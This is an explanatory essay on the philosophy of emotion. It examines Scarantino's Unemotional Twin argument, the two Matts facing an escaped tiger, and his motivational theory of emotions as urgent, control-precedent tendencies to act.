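# The Unemotional Twin problem: can two agents share beliefs, desires and feelings when only one has the emotion?

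## What an emotion involves, and three ways to copy an agent

The Unemotional Twin problem is an argument in the philosophy of emotion about what makes an action emotional. Philosophers often explain such an action by the mental states behind it. For example, a man runs from a tiger because he believes that it is dangerous and wants to avoid danger. Andrea Scarantino, in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions* (2014), objected that a second man could run with the same beliefs, desires and intentions but without fear. If so, those states are not enough to make the first man's flight emotional, and a theory that defines fear by them is incomplete. Scarantino first used the argument against theories that build emotions out of beliefs and desires, and then against theories that appeal to feelings or to the pleasantness and unpleasantness of emotions. Judging the argument requires knowing what an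 emotion involves and in what sense the second man is a copy of the first.

### The parts of an episode of fear

*Emotion* (2018), Scarantino and de Sousa's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the parts of a typical emotional episode using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear on the path. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous. His heart speeds up, his blood pressure rises, and he has an unpleasant feeling. His upper eyelids lift, his jaw drops, and his lips stretch sideways. He is inclined to flee, and his attention fixes on the bear. Disgust has the same kinds of parts. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone opens the fridge and finds spoiled food. Their heart slows, their nose wrinkles, and they think about getting rid of the food without touching it.

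The psychologist Magda Arnold introduced the term "appraisal" into emotion research for the process by which a person grasps what a situation means for them. Richard Lazarus, another psychologist, distinguished six dimensions of appraisal, including whether the situation bears on the person's goals, who deserves the blame for it, and how well the person can cope. Two hikers can therefore agree that the bear could kill them and still appraise it differently, if only one of them knows how to handle bears.

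Readiness to act is also different from action. The psychologist Nico Frijda, on whose work Scarantino builds, used the term "action tendencies" for states of readiness for actions that serve a certain end. In fear, that end is the person's own safety. A frightened person may run, freeze, shut a door, make a phone call or do nothing, and the tendency can be the same in every case.

Most writers on emotion accept that a typical episode of fear has all these parts, but they disagree about which are essential to it. Jesse Prinz called this the problem of parts. On a belief-desire theory, the hiker's fear is the belief that the bear is dangerous together with the desire to avoid dangerous things. On a perceptual theory, it is a perception. Prinz held in 2004, but no longer does, that the hiker perceives changes in his own body that stand for danger, while Christine Tappolet holds that he perceives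 the bear's dangerousness itself. On the attitudinal theory of Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, fear is an attitude of taking the bear as dangerous, which the hiker has by feeling his body ready to avoid it. On a motivational theory, as *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science* (Scarantino, 2024) defines it, fear is a motivation to act or at least has one as an essential part. Scarantino's own version requires the tendency to get away to take priority over whatever else the hiker was doing, which Frijda called control precedence. Deonna and Teroni also treat readiness to act as central, but unlike Scarantino, they think the person has to feel it.

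A natural way to test any of these answers is to imagine a second agent who has whatever the theory treats as essential but as little as possible of the rest, and ask whether he has anything worth calling fear. What the copy must share depends on the theory. A copy used to test a belief-desire theory must share the frightened man's beliefs and desires, while one used to test the theory that fear is a felt perception of danger must share that perception as well.

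### Direction of fit, aboutness and feeling

Philosophers commonly distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Suppose the hiker believes that the bear is fifty metres away. If it is actually twenty metres away, his belief is wrong and he ought to change it. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit because they are supposed to match how things are. Suppose he also wants the bear to be far away. If the bear is close, his desire isn't wrong, but the bear would have to move for the desire to be satisfied. Desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit because the world has to change to match them.

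Many philosophers also follow David Hume in holding that beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", so having a certain belief never guarantees having a certain desire. A wildlife photographer may agree with the hiker about how dangerous the bear is and still want to get closer. Belief-desire theorists include both states in their definition of fear because the belief alone would not explain why anyone runs.

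Emotions are hard to place in this scheme. If the bear turns out to be a tree stump, the hiker's fear should go away, just as a false belief should. But fear also motivates the hiker to change the world by getting farther from the bear. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts fear's need to match the facts as a difficulty for motivational theories, since a pure motivation, like a desire, wouldn't have to match them. Scarantino answers that emotions have both directions of fit.

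The hiker's fear is about the bear. Philosophers call this intentionality, a technical term unrelated to doing things on purpose, and they call the bear the intentional object of the fear. In 1884, William James proposed the simplest theory of emotion, on which fear is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. Intentionality remains a problem for this theory because the hiker is afraid of the bear, not of his heart rate.

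People fear things as different as bears, examinations and lonely streets, but they take everything they fear to be a danger of some sort. Lazarus called what an emotion is generally about its core relational theme. The theme of fear is danger, that of anger is offence, and that of sadness is loss. The theme sets a standard by which an emotion can be mistaken. Scarantino and de Sousa imagine a swimmer frightened by a realistic model shark that marine biologists are steering by remote control. The swimmer's fear is reasonable in one respect, because he has good evidence of danger, but it does not fit its object, because there is no danger.

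Finally, mental states can differ in their phenomenal character, which is what it is like to be in them. The phenomenal character of disgust includes the nausea a person feels at the sight of spoiled food and may include the sensation of wrinkling the nose, but not the wrinkled nose that other people see. Phenomenal character also includes valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of the state. A calm judgement that the bear is dangerous has little or none of the racing, unpleasant quality of fear, and critics have often raised this as an objection to the view that emotions are judgements. Theorists disagree about whether every emotion has a phenomenal character. James's theory rules out unfelt fear, but Scarantino's allows it because he defines an emotion by how it changes a person's readiness to act, whether or not the person feels the change.

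### Behaviourism and functionalism

Philosophers of mind often define a state by what it does, and they have done this in two ways that lead to very different notions of a copy.

Analytical behaviourists held that a mental state is a disposition to behave. On this view, to adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Henry's toothache is a disposition, other things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw. But what a belief leads someone to do depends on what else they believe and want. Gene may believe that it is going to rain and leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. Behaviourists therefore could not spell out the "other things being equal" condition without mentioning further mental states.

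The view also conflicts with how we ordinarily explain emotional behaviour. We suppose that Brad makes jealous scenes because he feels jealous. But Braddon-Mitchell (1998) points out in *Behaviourism, analytic* that if Brad's jealousy is just his tendency to make such scenes, it cannot cause them, since nothing causes itself.

Functionalists keep the idea that a mental state is what it is because of its connections, but they make those connections causal and partly internal. A state's functional role consists of what causes it, which other mental states it interacts with, and what behaviour it helps to produce. Bodily injury, for example, tends to cause pain, which in turn tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the pain, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state plays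 that role. A certain kind of nerve activity might play it in a human and some state of silicon might play it in an android, and both the human and the android would be in pain.

Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, illustrates the idea with a drinks machine that has two internal states. In the first state, a dime releases a Coke, while a nickel releases nothing and moves the machine into the second state. In the second state, a nickel releases a Coke, a dime releases a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Relations to coins, drinks and the first state fully define the second state, so levers could realise it as well as circuits could. Functionalists claim that human desires are states of this general sort in a system with a much longer set of rules, but they don't believe that the machine wants a nickel.

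### Duplicates of three kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example of believing that one has a dental appointment at two o'clock, which can show how copies of an agent differ. Suppose that Ruth and Tom both believe they have an appointment at two, want to be there, and intend to leave at half past one. Ruth keeps thinking of the appointment, so she glances at the clock and leaves on time. Tom keeps reading and doesn't look up until ten past two.

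Ruth and Tom are component duplicates with respect to the appointment because they have the same belief, desire and intention, regardless of what those states cause. Functional duplicates are agents whose inner states have the same causal relations to inputs, to each other and to behaviour. Ruth and Tom are not functional duplicates, because Ruth's belief directs her attention to the clock while Tom's leaves his on the book. An android with quite different insides could be a functional duplicate of Ruth if, for each of her states, it had a state that did everything hers does, and it would then leave at half past one.

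A behavioural duplicate of an agent would behave as that agent does in every circumstance, whatever goes on inside. Every functional duplicate of Ruth is also a behavioural duplicate, because effects on behaviour are part of a functional role, but a behavioural duplicate need not be a functional one. Imagine an impersonator who knows that she herself has no appointment, but who would do exactly what Ruth would do in any situation, for the sake of the performance. She lacks Ruth's belief, and her behaviour comes from a different inner arrangement. Hilary Putnam used such cases against behaviourism in 1963. He described perfect actors who are in pain but have all the behavioural dispositions of people who are not, and perfect pretenders who are not in pain but have all the dispositions of people who are. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, concludes more generally that a system could have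 the right inputs and outputs for a given desire and still lack the desire, because its internal states are wrong.

One might object that if functionalists are right to define beliefs by what they do, Ruth and Tom cannot have the same belief, since it does such different things in them. But a functional definition normally covers only what a state tends to do, and only some of that. Tom's belief would also have sent him out of the door on time if the book had been duller. There is still a real question about how much of a state's influence belongs in its definition. A theorist who defines a desire partly by how strongly it holds attention will find fewer component duplicates.

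The Unemotional Twin is only a component duplicate, meaning that he shares with the frightened man the states on some theory's list. The two differ in what they attend to, how their bodies react and what they do, so an onlooker could tell them apart at once. The twin also differs from a philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature with a person's complete physical or functional organisation but no experience. The description of the twin allows him experiences, and Scarantino is willing to suppose that he feels the tiger's dangerousness just as the frightened man does. A functionalist can accept the twin, since the two men differ in functional organisation and can therefore be expected to differ in emotion. Block's objection to functionalism, that something could play the causal role of pain without being pain, requires a much more exact copy.

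## The thought experiment of Regular Matt and Twin Matt

Scarantino designed the unemotional twin to test the belief-desire theory of fear. Defenders of the theory identify a man's fear of a tiger with his belief that the tiger is dangerous and his desire to avoid dangerous things. This pair does not determine whether he will run, climb or hide, so they explain what he does by a second pair, which they take the first to cause. If he runs, it is because he wants to get away from the tiger and believes that running will get him away. A test of the theory therefore requires a twin who shares both pairs with the frightened man.

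### The tiger and the closed exit

Scarantino imagines two men, Regular Matt, who works in a bank, and Twin Matt, who belongs to Delta Force, an American special operations unit. They have the same intelligence, moral values, age, physical ability and eyesight, but Twin Matt's training has taught him not to become afraid in dangerous circumstances. The two are visiting a circus after hours when they realise that a tiger has escaped from its enclosure. Each believes that the tiger is dangerous and wants to avoid dangerous things. Each therefore wants to get away from it, believes that he can do so by running, and runs.

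Twin Matt assesses the situation coldly. He remembers where he came in and moves quickly towards that exit, picking up a small child on the way. He doesn't sweat or tremble. When he finds the door closed from the outside, he remembers a documentary that recommended standing still and not looking at the tiger. He stands motionless, holding the child, while the tiger approaches.

Regular Matt trembles and sweats heavily. He too has just come through the nearest exit, but he forgets where it is. He mistakes a shadow for a second tiger, runs in a random direction and tramples a small child, leaving him face down on the ground. He eventually reaches a faraway exit, but it is also closed from the outside. He remembers seeing a documentary about the advantages of standing still, but he cannot bring himself to do it. Instead he climbs a small tree, well within the tiger's reach.

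Both men have the same advice in mind at the closed doors, so ignorance does not explain why only one of them stands still. In *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, Yip supposes that Twin Matt passes the advice on just as the tiger breaks loose. Regular Matt might still be unable to follow it. Twin Matt takes the trouble to save a child, so he does not stay calm because he cares less about what happens.

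### Three marks of emotional action

People use emotions to explain many things, from a racing heart to a letter of complaint about yesterday's insult. Scarantino focuses on impulsive emotional actions because he considers them the most typical. These are intentional actions done in the heat of the moment, such as slapping someone in anger. He describes three characteristics of such actions, and Regular Matt's flight has all of them.

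The first mark is impulsivity, which combines urgency with a partial use of information. Urgency is a preference for acting sooner rather than later. It differs from speed, since Twin Matt also moves quickly. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, illustrate the difference with a man who believes that heavy snow may bring down his roof and wants to get his family to safety. If only that belief and desire moved him, he would hurry in proportion to how likely he thought a collapse was, and he would collect whatever the family needed on the way. If he acted from fear, he might mistake an ordinary crack for the start of the collapse, forget the children's coats and shout contradictory instructions. Urgency can even continue after the action has achieved its purpose. In an example from the philosopher Craig DeLancey, a man enraged at the dog that attacked his daughter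 keeps shooting it long after it is clearly dead.

People feeling an emotion also gather less information than they could, and the emotion biases how they remember, perceive and weigh what they have. Regular Matt forgets the exit and misperceives a shadow. Scarantino doesn't consider this irrational in itself, since someone whose house is on fire may not have time to consider everything relevant. Most of his examples end badly, but Regular Matt could have run in terror straight to the right door, and his flight would have been just as emotional. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Twin Matt making better decisions.

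The second mark is constrained flexibility. Fear is more flexible than a reflex, such as recoiling from a car that suddenly looms, because a frightened person can respond to the same danger in many ways. But someone frightened by a tiger generally won't take a nap or try to pet it, and frightened people find some actions very hard even when those actions would help them.

Twin Matt is more flexible than Regular Matt, even though flexibility is one of the marks of emotional action and only Regular Matt has the emotion. Twin Matt heads for an exit, rescues a child along the way, and stops running when he learns that the door is closed. Regular Matt also changes what he does, from running to climbing, but only within limits set by his fear, which rule out standing still. Belief-desire theories can easily explain flexibility, since a desire to avoid danger can lead to running in one situation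 and standing still in another. They have more trouble explaining why Regular Matt's options are limited. If he wants to be safe and believes that standing still is the safest thing to do, that desire and belief give him reason to stand still and no reason to climb the tree.

The third mark is involuntary bodily change, including changes in face, voice and posture and autonomic changes such as sweating and a faster heartbeat. These vary considerably between episodes of fear, so no single change is a test for fear. Scarantino and Nielsen keep this mark and impulsivity but no longer list flexibility separately. The omission matters little because Regular Matt's inability to stand still is largely an effect of his urgency.

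### The argument and its general form

The argument that Scarantino draws from the case runs as follows.

1. If certain beliefs, desires and intentions are enough to make an action emotional, then every action that they cause is emotional.
2. The same beliefs, desires and intentions cause both Regular Matt's flight and Twin Matt's.
3. Regular Matt's flight is emotional, but Twin Matt's is not.
4. Therefore, those beliefs, desires and intentions are not enough to make an action emotional.

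The argument is valid. The first premise only spells out what "enough" means, and the second is part of the description of the case. The third is less secure, because the marks are typical of emotional actions rather than necessary to them. Scarantino counts a letter of complaint about one's boss as an emotional action even if its author plans it carefully and writes it the next day, provided that the anger has not entirely gone. So although Twin Matt's flight is calm and has none of the marks, this does not by itself prove that it is unemotional. The third premise also relies on Scarantino's stipulation that Twin Matt is not afraid.

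Scarantino generalises from the tiger to what he calls the Unemotional Twin Action Problem. Whatever beliefs, desires and intentions a theorist cites to explain an emotional action, an unemotional action could have exactly the same ones behind it. The same method can be applied to anger using another of his examples, a woman who slaps her lover after reading his flirtatious email to someone else. Suppose she believes he has wronged her and wants to punish him. Her twin has the same belief and desire, but she has considered the consequences, her pulse is steady, and she slaps him as a deliberate punishment. Each emotion needs its own example, because a single case about fear cannot establish a claim about all emotional actions.

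Scarantino and Nielsen discuss an example involving grief, in which a man named John rolls around in his dead wife's clothes. The philosopher Michael Smith explains this by John's desire to roll around in the clothes and his belief that he can do so by doing just what he is doing. Scarantino and Nielsen reply that John could have the same desire and belief if he had a fetish for the clothes and felt neither grief nor any other emotion.

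This example is less convincing than the tiger example. When Scarantino and Nielsen consider whether the grieving John might have the stronger desire, they deny that a fetish must grab attention any less. But a man with such a fetish may also be in a hurry and have a racing heart. His action would then have both marks they retain, and would count as unemotional only because they assume he feels no emotion. In the tiger example, the marks are visibly missing.

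A belief-desire theorist might answer that the two versions of John differ in the source of their desire, which is grief in one and a fetish in the other. This answer would not work in the tiger case if fear consists of the belief that the tiger is dangerous and the desire to avoid dangerous things. Both Matts have that belief and desire, which lead each of them to want to get away and to run.

Scarantino says that a similar example in Nash's *Cognitive theories of emotion* (1989) inspired the two Matts. Nash had already made a closely related complaint in his doctoral dissertation, *An Approach to the Theory of Emotion* (1986). There he criticised a theory, endorsed by William Alston and William Lyons, on which an emotion consists of evaluative beliefs, desires, bodily changes and sensations. Nash objected that, on this theory, only the evaluations and desires did much to cause action. Being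 emotionally affected, which the theory analysed as bodily changes and sensations, had no central part in causing it. He concluded that the theory underestimated how unreasonable emotional action often is.

Drawing on Descartes, Nash proposed that emotional people fix their attention on the object of the emotion and overvalue it relative to their unemotional beliefs. At the circus, Regular Matt would be able to attend to little besides the tiger and would evaluate it as worse than his own sober beliefs warrant. Nash and Scarantino agree that ordinary beliefs and desires don't fully account for emotion, but Nash looks for the missing element in attention and evaluation, and Scarantino in an urgent tendency to act.

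### From emotional action to emotion

Even if the numbered argument succeeds, its conclusion is only about emotional action, and Scarantino also wants to show that fear is not a combination of beliefs and desires. A belief-desire theorist could accept the conclusion about action and reject the claim about fear. On her view, both Matts are afraid, since both believe they are in danger and want to avoid it. Regular Matt panics because he has had no training, while his twin's fear leads to an orderly retreat, just as a brave person may be afraid and act calmly.

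To rule this out, Scarantino needs another premise linking emotional action to emotion, such as that an emotion is whatever explains the emotional character of the actions it causes. If fear has to explain the urgency and trembling of Regular Matt's flight, and the beliefs and desires he shares with Twin Matt do not explain them, then fear must be something other than, or at least more than, those beliefs and desires. Scarantino commits himself to such a premise when he requires any viable theory of emotions to explain the three marks.

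The premise fits ordinary explanations, in which we mention a man's fear to explain why he forgot the exit or could not stand still. In his 2024 chapter on motivational theories, Scarantino reports that John Dewey had a similar thought, asking why we would care so much about fear and anger if they did not help explain why people flee and attack. Dewey was arguing against William James, who would have rejected the premise because he attributed the trembling and the flight to instincts and took the emotion to be only the feeling of them.

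Some present-day theorists also define emotions as feelings, and they too can distinguish an emotion from the cause of emotional behaviour. Scarantino replies that it is more fruitful to identify emotions with motivations, partly because researchers can then study them in animals whose feelings they have no agreed way to measure, but he does not expect this to convince his opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion divides theories into those that treat emotions as experiences, as evaluations and as motivations, and finds that none appears immune to counterexamples. A premise that only motivational theorists have much reason to accept cannot settle the dispute between the three groups.

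The premise must not be too strong, either. If it required an emotion always to produce actions with the three marks, every theory would fail, including Scarantino's own, because he accepts that people can be angry and do nothing about it. Someone whose boss insults him at a meeting may be ready to hit back and then decide that his career matters more. A more careful version is that an emotion explains the marks when it moves a person to act on the spot. The beliefs and desires that the twins share do move Twin Matt to act on the spot, but his actions lack the marks.

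A belief-desire theorist can reply that a cause produces its effect only under the right conditions. A spark explains an explosion in a room full of gas, even though the same spark would not cause one in fresh air. Perhaps Regular Matt's belief and desire likewise explain his panic, given his untrained nerves.

But this answer makes it difficult to distinguish Twin Matt from a frightened man who controls himself. A firefighter might walk to the exit as the drill requires while his heart pounds and he longs to run. Unlike Twin Matt, he has something to overcome, although both believe that they are in danger and want to avoid it. If fear were just that belief and desire, the two would be equally afraid. The theorist could reply that the firefighter also has a desire to run, which Twin Matt lacks. She would then be conceding that a general desire to avoid danger is not enough for fear, and trying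 to explain the difference by a more specific desire.

### Whether the stipulation is coherent

Scarantino describes Twin Matt as a soldier whose training has taught him not to become afraid, rather than to master his fear. Once we accept this, we can give a shorter argument that doesn't mention action. Twin Matt has Regular Matt's beliefs and desires but is not afraid, so having them is not the same as being afraid.

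A belief-desire theorist, however, thinks that nobody could have those beliefs and desires without being afraid, and Scarantino cannot refute her merely by stipulating that somebody does. He has to persuade us that such a man is possible, and to a large extent he succeeds. We can easily understand how someone could recognise a deadly danger, want to survive it and act coolly to do so, and the description contains no obvious contradiction.

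The two men may share less than they are supposed to. When Regular Matt mistakes a shadow for a tiger, he presumably comes to believe that there are two tigers, and his twin does not. Twin Matt intends to carry a child to safety, while Regular Matt does not. By the end, one man intends to stand still and the other to climb a tree. They share the beliefs and desires they have when they start running, but not all those they form later. Scarantino can answer that the later differences are effects of fear and were not part of the theory's account of what fear is. His opponent can suspect that the men already differed at the start in some way the story leaves out.

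She might say this difference lies in what they believe or want. Perhaps Regular Matt has a stronger desire to get away, though Scarantino considers this suggestion and rejects it. Yip argues that emotions change which desires are active in a person and how strong they are. If so, Regular Matt's fear will have changed his desires, and a man without the fear will not have quite the same ones.

Alternatively, the twins might differ in feeling. A theorist who thinks fear is a feeling can agree that the shared beliefs and desires are not enough for fear, and say that Twin Matt lacks the dread. Even some belief-desire theorists can say this. Scarantino's target is the view that beliefs and desires are parts of an emotion, but the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein holds that they cause an emotion, which is itself a feeling. On Reisenzein's view, a man could have the beliefs and desires that usually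 cause fear without being afraid, if his training prevented them from causing it.

Scarantino tries to block this move by supposing that both men feel the tiger to be dangerous, but that supposition is also open to doubt. In *Motivating Emotional Content*, a thesis Scarantino supervised, Sheredos argues that an emotion's content both describes how things are and directs a person to do something. If that is right, feeling the tiger's danger as a frightened man does may already involve feeling that one must get away, in which case Twin Matt could not have the feeling without the urge.

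## The motivational view: an emotion is an urgent tendency to act

Regular Matt and Twin Matt both want to get away from the tiger, but only Regular Matt finds it hard to do anything else. Motivational theorists take this difficulty as a clue that fear is an urge to reach safety that takes priority over the person's other aims. On their view, someone can believe that he is in danger and want to escape without having that urge.

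The view easily explains why emotions and actions go together. Someone who is angry with an employee is more likely to fire him than to buy him concert tickets. Scarantino points out that theorists who deny that anger motivates people need another explanation of this pattern. The view also helps explain how emotions could have evolved, because natural selection favours animals for what they do. A theorist who identifies fear with a feeling has to add an account of how the feeling changes behaviour. A motivational theorist instead has to say which motivations are emotions, since Twin Matt also has a motive to run.

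### From Dewey to Simon's interrupt system

In 1895 John Dewey proposed that when we call a man resentful, we mainly mean that he has become ready to act in certain ways, rather than that he has a certain feeling. Behaviourists later emphasised the link between emotion and behaviour even more, but as Scarantino observes, they did not treat emotions as causes. B. F. Skinner called them "excellent examples of the fictional causes" to which people attribute behaviour.

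Psychologists who returned to the idea that emotions cause actions had trouble saying how emotions differ from other motives. Leeper argued in 1948 that emotions are motives because they arouse, sustain and direct activity. Duffy objected the same year that nothing in his account separated emotional processes from other motives. Twin Matt illustrates her objection, since his desire to escape also arouses, sustains and directs his activity.

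In 1967 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested a way to distinguish emotions from other states. He asked how a system that can attend to only a few things at once manages to pursue many goals. Taking the goals in turn works well until something urgent happens, such as a predator appearing while an animal is eating. Simon therefore argued that organisms also need an interrupt system, which monitors the environment for urgent needs and replaces the current goal when it detects one. The trigger might be a loud noise, intense hunger or the memory of an insult, and the interruption brings bodily arousal that the person may feel. Simon saw a close connection between this system and what people usually call emotional behaviour. He also thought that any information-processing system, including a computer, could have one.

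Simon contrasted emotion with motivation, but Scarantino suggests using Simon's idea to distinguish two kinds of motivation, one driven by the urgency of a goal and another that lets a person pursue goals in sequence. This improves on Leeper's view but doesn't separate the twins. Twin Matt also stops looking round the circus as soon as he notices the tiger, so fear must involve more than a sudden change of goal. The difference is that only Regular Matt's new goal disrupts his memory and perception.

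### Control precedence

Nico Frijda's 1986 theory, which builds on his notion of an action tendency, covers this later stage. Such a tendency serves what Scarantino calls a relational goal, meaning a goal that concerns how the person stands to something else. In fear the goal is one's own safety, in anger it is to remove an obstruction, and in disgust it is to remove the disgusting object. These goals are abstract, as the goals of ordinary plans often are. Someone who has decided to be at school by ten can take the bus at 9.20 or the subway at 9.30, which require different movements.

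People have many action tendencies that are not emotions, such as a tendency to scratch their heads when thinking hard or to order spicy food in Thai restaurants. Frijda held that a tendency is emotional only if it has control precedence. He wrote that such tendencies "clamor for attention and for execution". Scarantino divides control precedence into two components, Precedence and Preparation.

Precedence concerns how the tendency affects everything else the person is doing or thinking. A tendency with precedence interrupts other activities, holds attention, persists when interrupted, and directs memory, inference and perception toward its goal. This is why Regular Matt can forget an exit he has just used and mistake a shadow for a tiger.

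Someone can be ready to act without preparing to act, but getting ready involves preparation. A guest who would leave a party if asked is ready to leave, while a guest who has her coat on and is watching for a gap in the conversation is getting ready to leave. In fear, much of the preparation is bodily, and the frightened person also watches for a chance to act.

The two components come in degrees. Fear of a charging tiger has both to the highest degree, while a speaker's fear of a possibly hostile audience has them to a much lower one. Scarantino accepts that some states will be neither clearly emotions nor clearly something else. This is not a serious problem, because ordinary talk of being slightly nervous is just as vague. But it means there could be a series of soldiers between the two Matts, each a little better trained than the last, with no first one who is unafraid. The thought experiment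 uses a man at the far end of the series.

### From the tiger to the tree: two levels of control

On Scarantino's account, a tendency with control precedence is the first of two levels of control and does not move the body by itself. The second level consists of general-purpose capacities that he calls rational control, which people also use when they feel no emotion. He takes the idea of two levels from Gallistel's work on animal behaviour. A higher level sets a general direction by making a family of actions more available, and lower levels fill in the details to suit the circumstances.

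The process starts when a person experiences or remembers an event, such as an insult from their boss. The person appraises the event as an offence. This appraisal activates the anger system, which produces a tendency to attack that has control precedence.

Rational control then does two jobs. Compatibility control checks the tendency against the person's other goals and values, such as whether getting back at the boss would damage the employee's career, or whether cursing at him in the meeting would be worse than confronting him afterwards. Executive control finds suitable means and guides the movements, including those needed to land a slap if the employee decides to slap his boss after the meeting.

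The tendency can have three outcomes. If the two levels quickly produce an intention to act now, the result is an impulsive emotional action. If compatibility control rejects every form of revenge, the tendency dies out, although an observer may notice traces of it in the employee's face and body for a little while. If the intention is to act later, for example by writing a letter of complaint, the result is a planned emotional action.

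A planned action counts as emotional only if it serves the goal of the original tendency, the person formed the intention while the tendency was active, and some of the tendency remains when the person acts. An employee who spends the night imagining that he slaps his boss in front of everyone still has enough of the tendency when he writes a letter, even if his pulse is normal by then. But a speaker who takes a beta blocker because she expects to be afraid is not acting from fear, since she is only reasoning about a fear she may have later.

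These conditions are relevant to the claim that Twin Matt's flight is unemotional, since its calmness alone could not establish this. On Scarantino's theory, the flight is unemotional because no tendency with control precedence causes it. But someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept this test.

Both Matts see the tiger and judge that it is dangerous, but only in Regular Matt does this activate a powerful tendency to avoid it. He has to exercise both kinds of control with that tendency already in place. He would ordinarily care about not trampling a child, but compatibility control hardly has time to work. In exercising executive control, he has to find a way out using a poor memory of the building. Without such a tendency, Twin Matt checks his options against his values and looks for the best means, as he would in planning a journey, so he remembers the exit and picks up the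 child.

At the closed door, Regular Matt's tendency limits him in two ways. It favours actions that could keep him safe, so he doesn't consider taking a nap or a pill to stop feeling afraid. It also makes some safe actions hard to carry out, such as standing still, because he is ready to do the opposite. The bodily changes of an emotion can also limit what someone can do. For example, it is hard to thread a needle with hands shaking from rage.

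The theory also easily distinguishes Twin Matt from a frightened firefighter who walks calmly to the exit, because the firefighter has the tendency to act but controls it, whereas Twin Matt doesn't have the tendency at all.

It is less clear why the same judgement of danger produces the tendency in only one of the Matts. The training may have broken the connection between appraisal and tendency, or Twin Matt may appraise the situation differently, as one he can cope with. Scarantino can accept either explanation, because he doesn't think the appraisal is part of the fear.

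Some emotional behaviour does not pass through both levels. A person recoils from a suddenly looming car before rational control can intervene. Frijda doubted that such reflexes were emotional. Scarantino counts them as emotional if they share a goal with an emotional tendency, so the recoil is part of fear but the knee jerk is not emotional. Kicking a door in anger raises a different difficulty because it does not remove the obstruction. Scarantino and Nielsen classify it as a displaced action, the kind animals perform when their motives conflict or when something prevents them from acting on a motive.

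### Scarantino's definition and the double function of emotions

Scarantino defines an emotion as "a prioritizing action control system" whose function is to achieve a relational goal while correlating with a core relational theme. Fear, for example, has the function of getting people to safety when there is danger. The system produces either tendencies to act or refrain from acting that have control precedence, or reflexes. Frijda identified the emotion with the urgent tendency itself, while Scarantino identifies it with the system that produces the tendency, and uses "emotion episode" for what happens when the system is active.

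Scarantino defines a function as a past effect that explains why something still exists. Fear exists today because it helped earlier animals survive by getting them to safety when they were in danger. Other emotions may exist because of cultural selection. He suggests that gratitude, for example, may have spread because it strengthens cooperation among unrelated people.

This double function gives an emotion both directions of fit. The fear system is supposed to track danger and to bring about safety.

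The tracking side explains how fear can be mistaken, which a tendency alone could not do. Scarantino compares two submersibles. One happens to make a cracking sound when the water pressure passes a certain limit, and the other has an alarm designed to sound at that limit. If both stay silent above the limit, only the alarm is defective. A mere disposition to avoid tigers is like the cracking sound, but fear is like the alarm, and it is mistaken when it responds to something harmless.

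The definition also separates emotions that feel much the same. The function of shame is to hide a flawed self when a person fails to live up to an ideal, while the function of guilt is to make up for a wrong. They could therefore be different emotions even if they involved the same bodily changes and feelings.

The definition includes neither feelings nor appraisals. Scarantino accepts that appraisals are the standard causes of emotions, but he allows that a drug or direct brain stimulation might activate the fear system without one. He also does not think that an emotion has to be felt. A sea slug may have urgent avoidance tendencies even if it has no experiences. When people do feel an emotion, they feel the tendency taking control as it interrupts what they were doing, narrows their attention and changes their face and body. These feelings may make behaviour more vigorous and flexible,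 but on this view the tendency could perform its main function without them.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who edited the volume in which Scarantino's theory appeared, adopt a motivational account of certain basic human emotions in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023). They explain values such as the shameful, the disgusting and the funny in terms of the emotions that fit them. If shame were partly the judgement that something is shameful, explaining the shameful in terms of shame would be circular. Treating shame as a distinctive kind of motivation avoids this circularity.

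### Joy, sadness and vague goals

Fear suits the motivational view unusually well, since it is easy to say what a frightened person is trying to achieve. Joy can energize someone without giving her a particular goal. Sadness, grief and depression seem to pose the opposite problem, because they make people less willing to do anything. Frijda widened his definition to cover these cases. He described joy as a general activation and sadness as a "null state", and counted both as changes in readiness to act.

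Scarantino prefers to say that joy and sadness have goals, but very unspecific ones. A joyful person is ready to play, explore and engage with the world in general, so joy has the goal of "relating as such", while sadness has the goal of not relating. Both emotions can have control precedence. For example, a depressed student's withdrawal may persist even though she wants to finish her degree and please her partner, and she may have to work against it to get anything done.

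The psychologist Agnes Moors has called this strategy abstract reframing. As Scarantino reports, she objects that the more broadly a theorist describes a tendency, the less the description helps us predict what a person will do next. The objection is stronger for joy than for sadness, because an inclination to engage with the world rules out very little behaviour, while withdrawal from friends, work and hobbies is a recognisable pattern.

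Anger presents a similar choice. An angry person may attack a colleague or avoid her. Describing anger as a tendency to relate negatively to whatever obstructs one's goals covers both cases, but it no longer picks out a special solution to a special problem. In 2011, Frijda and Parrott instead allowed one emotion to involve several kinds of readiness to act, but they could then no longer tell emotions apart by their tendencies alone. A theorist could also restrict the view to emotions with fairly definite goals, such as fear and disgust. This would not affect the argument from the tiger, but the view would no longer be a theory of all emotions.

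### Hunger, craving and compulsion

If anything that seizes control of a person were an emotion, extreme hunger would be one, since it interrupts other activities and makes food hard to ignore. The second half of Scarantino's definition doesn't exclude it either, because hunger has the function of getting an animal to eat when its supplies are low. Scarantino offers two replies. One is to accept that hunger and fear belong together, as the psychologist Dalbir Bindra argued in 1969. The other is to add conditions that exclude hunger. Hunger comes in cycles and depends on a system that keeps the body's internal state in balance, while emotions usually respond to events outside the body. Scarantino thinks the choice should depend on which classification proves more useful in research. That is reasonable if the aim is to find scientific categories, but it gives up on capturing the ordinary concept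 of an emotion, on which hunger and fear are quite different.

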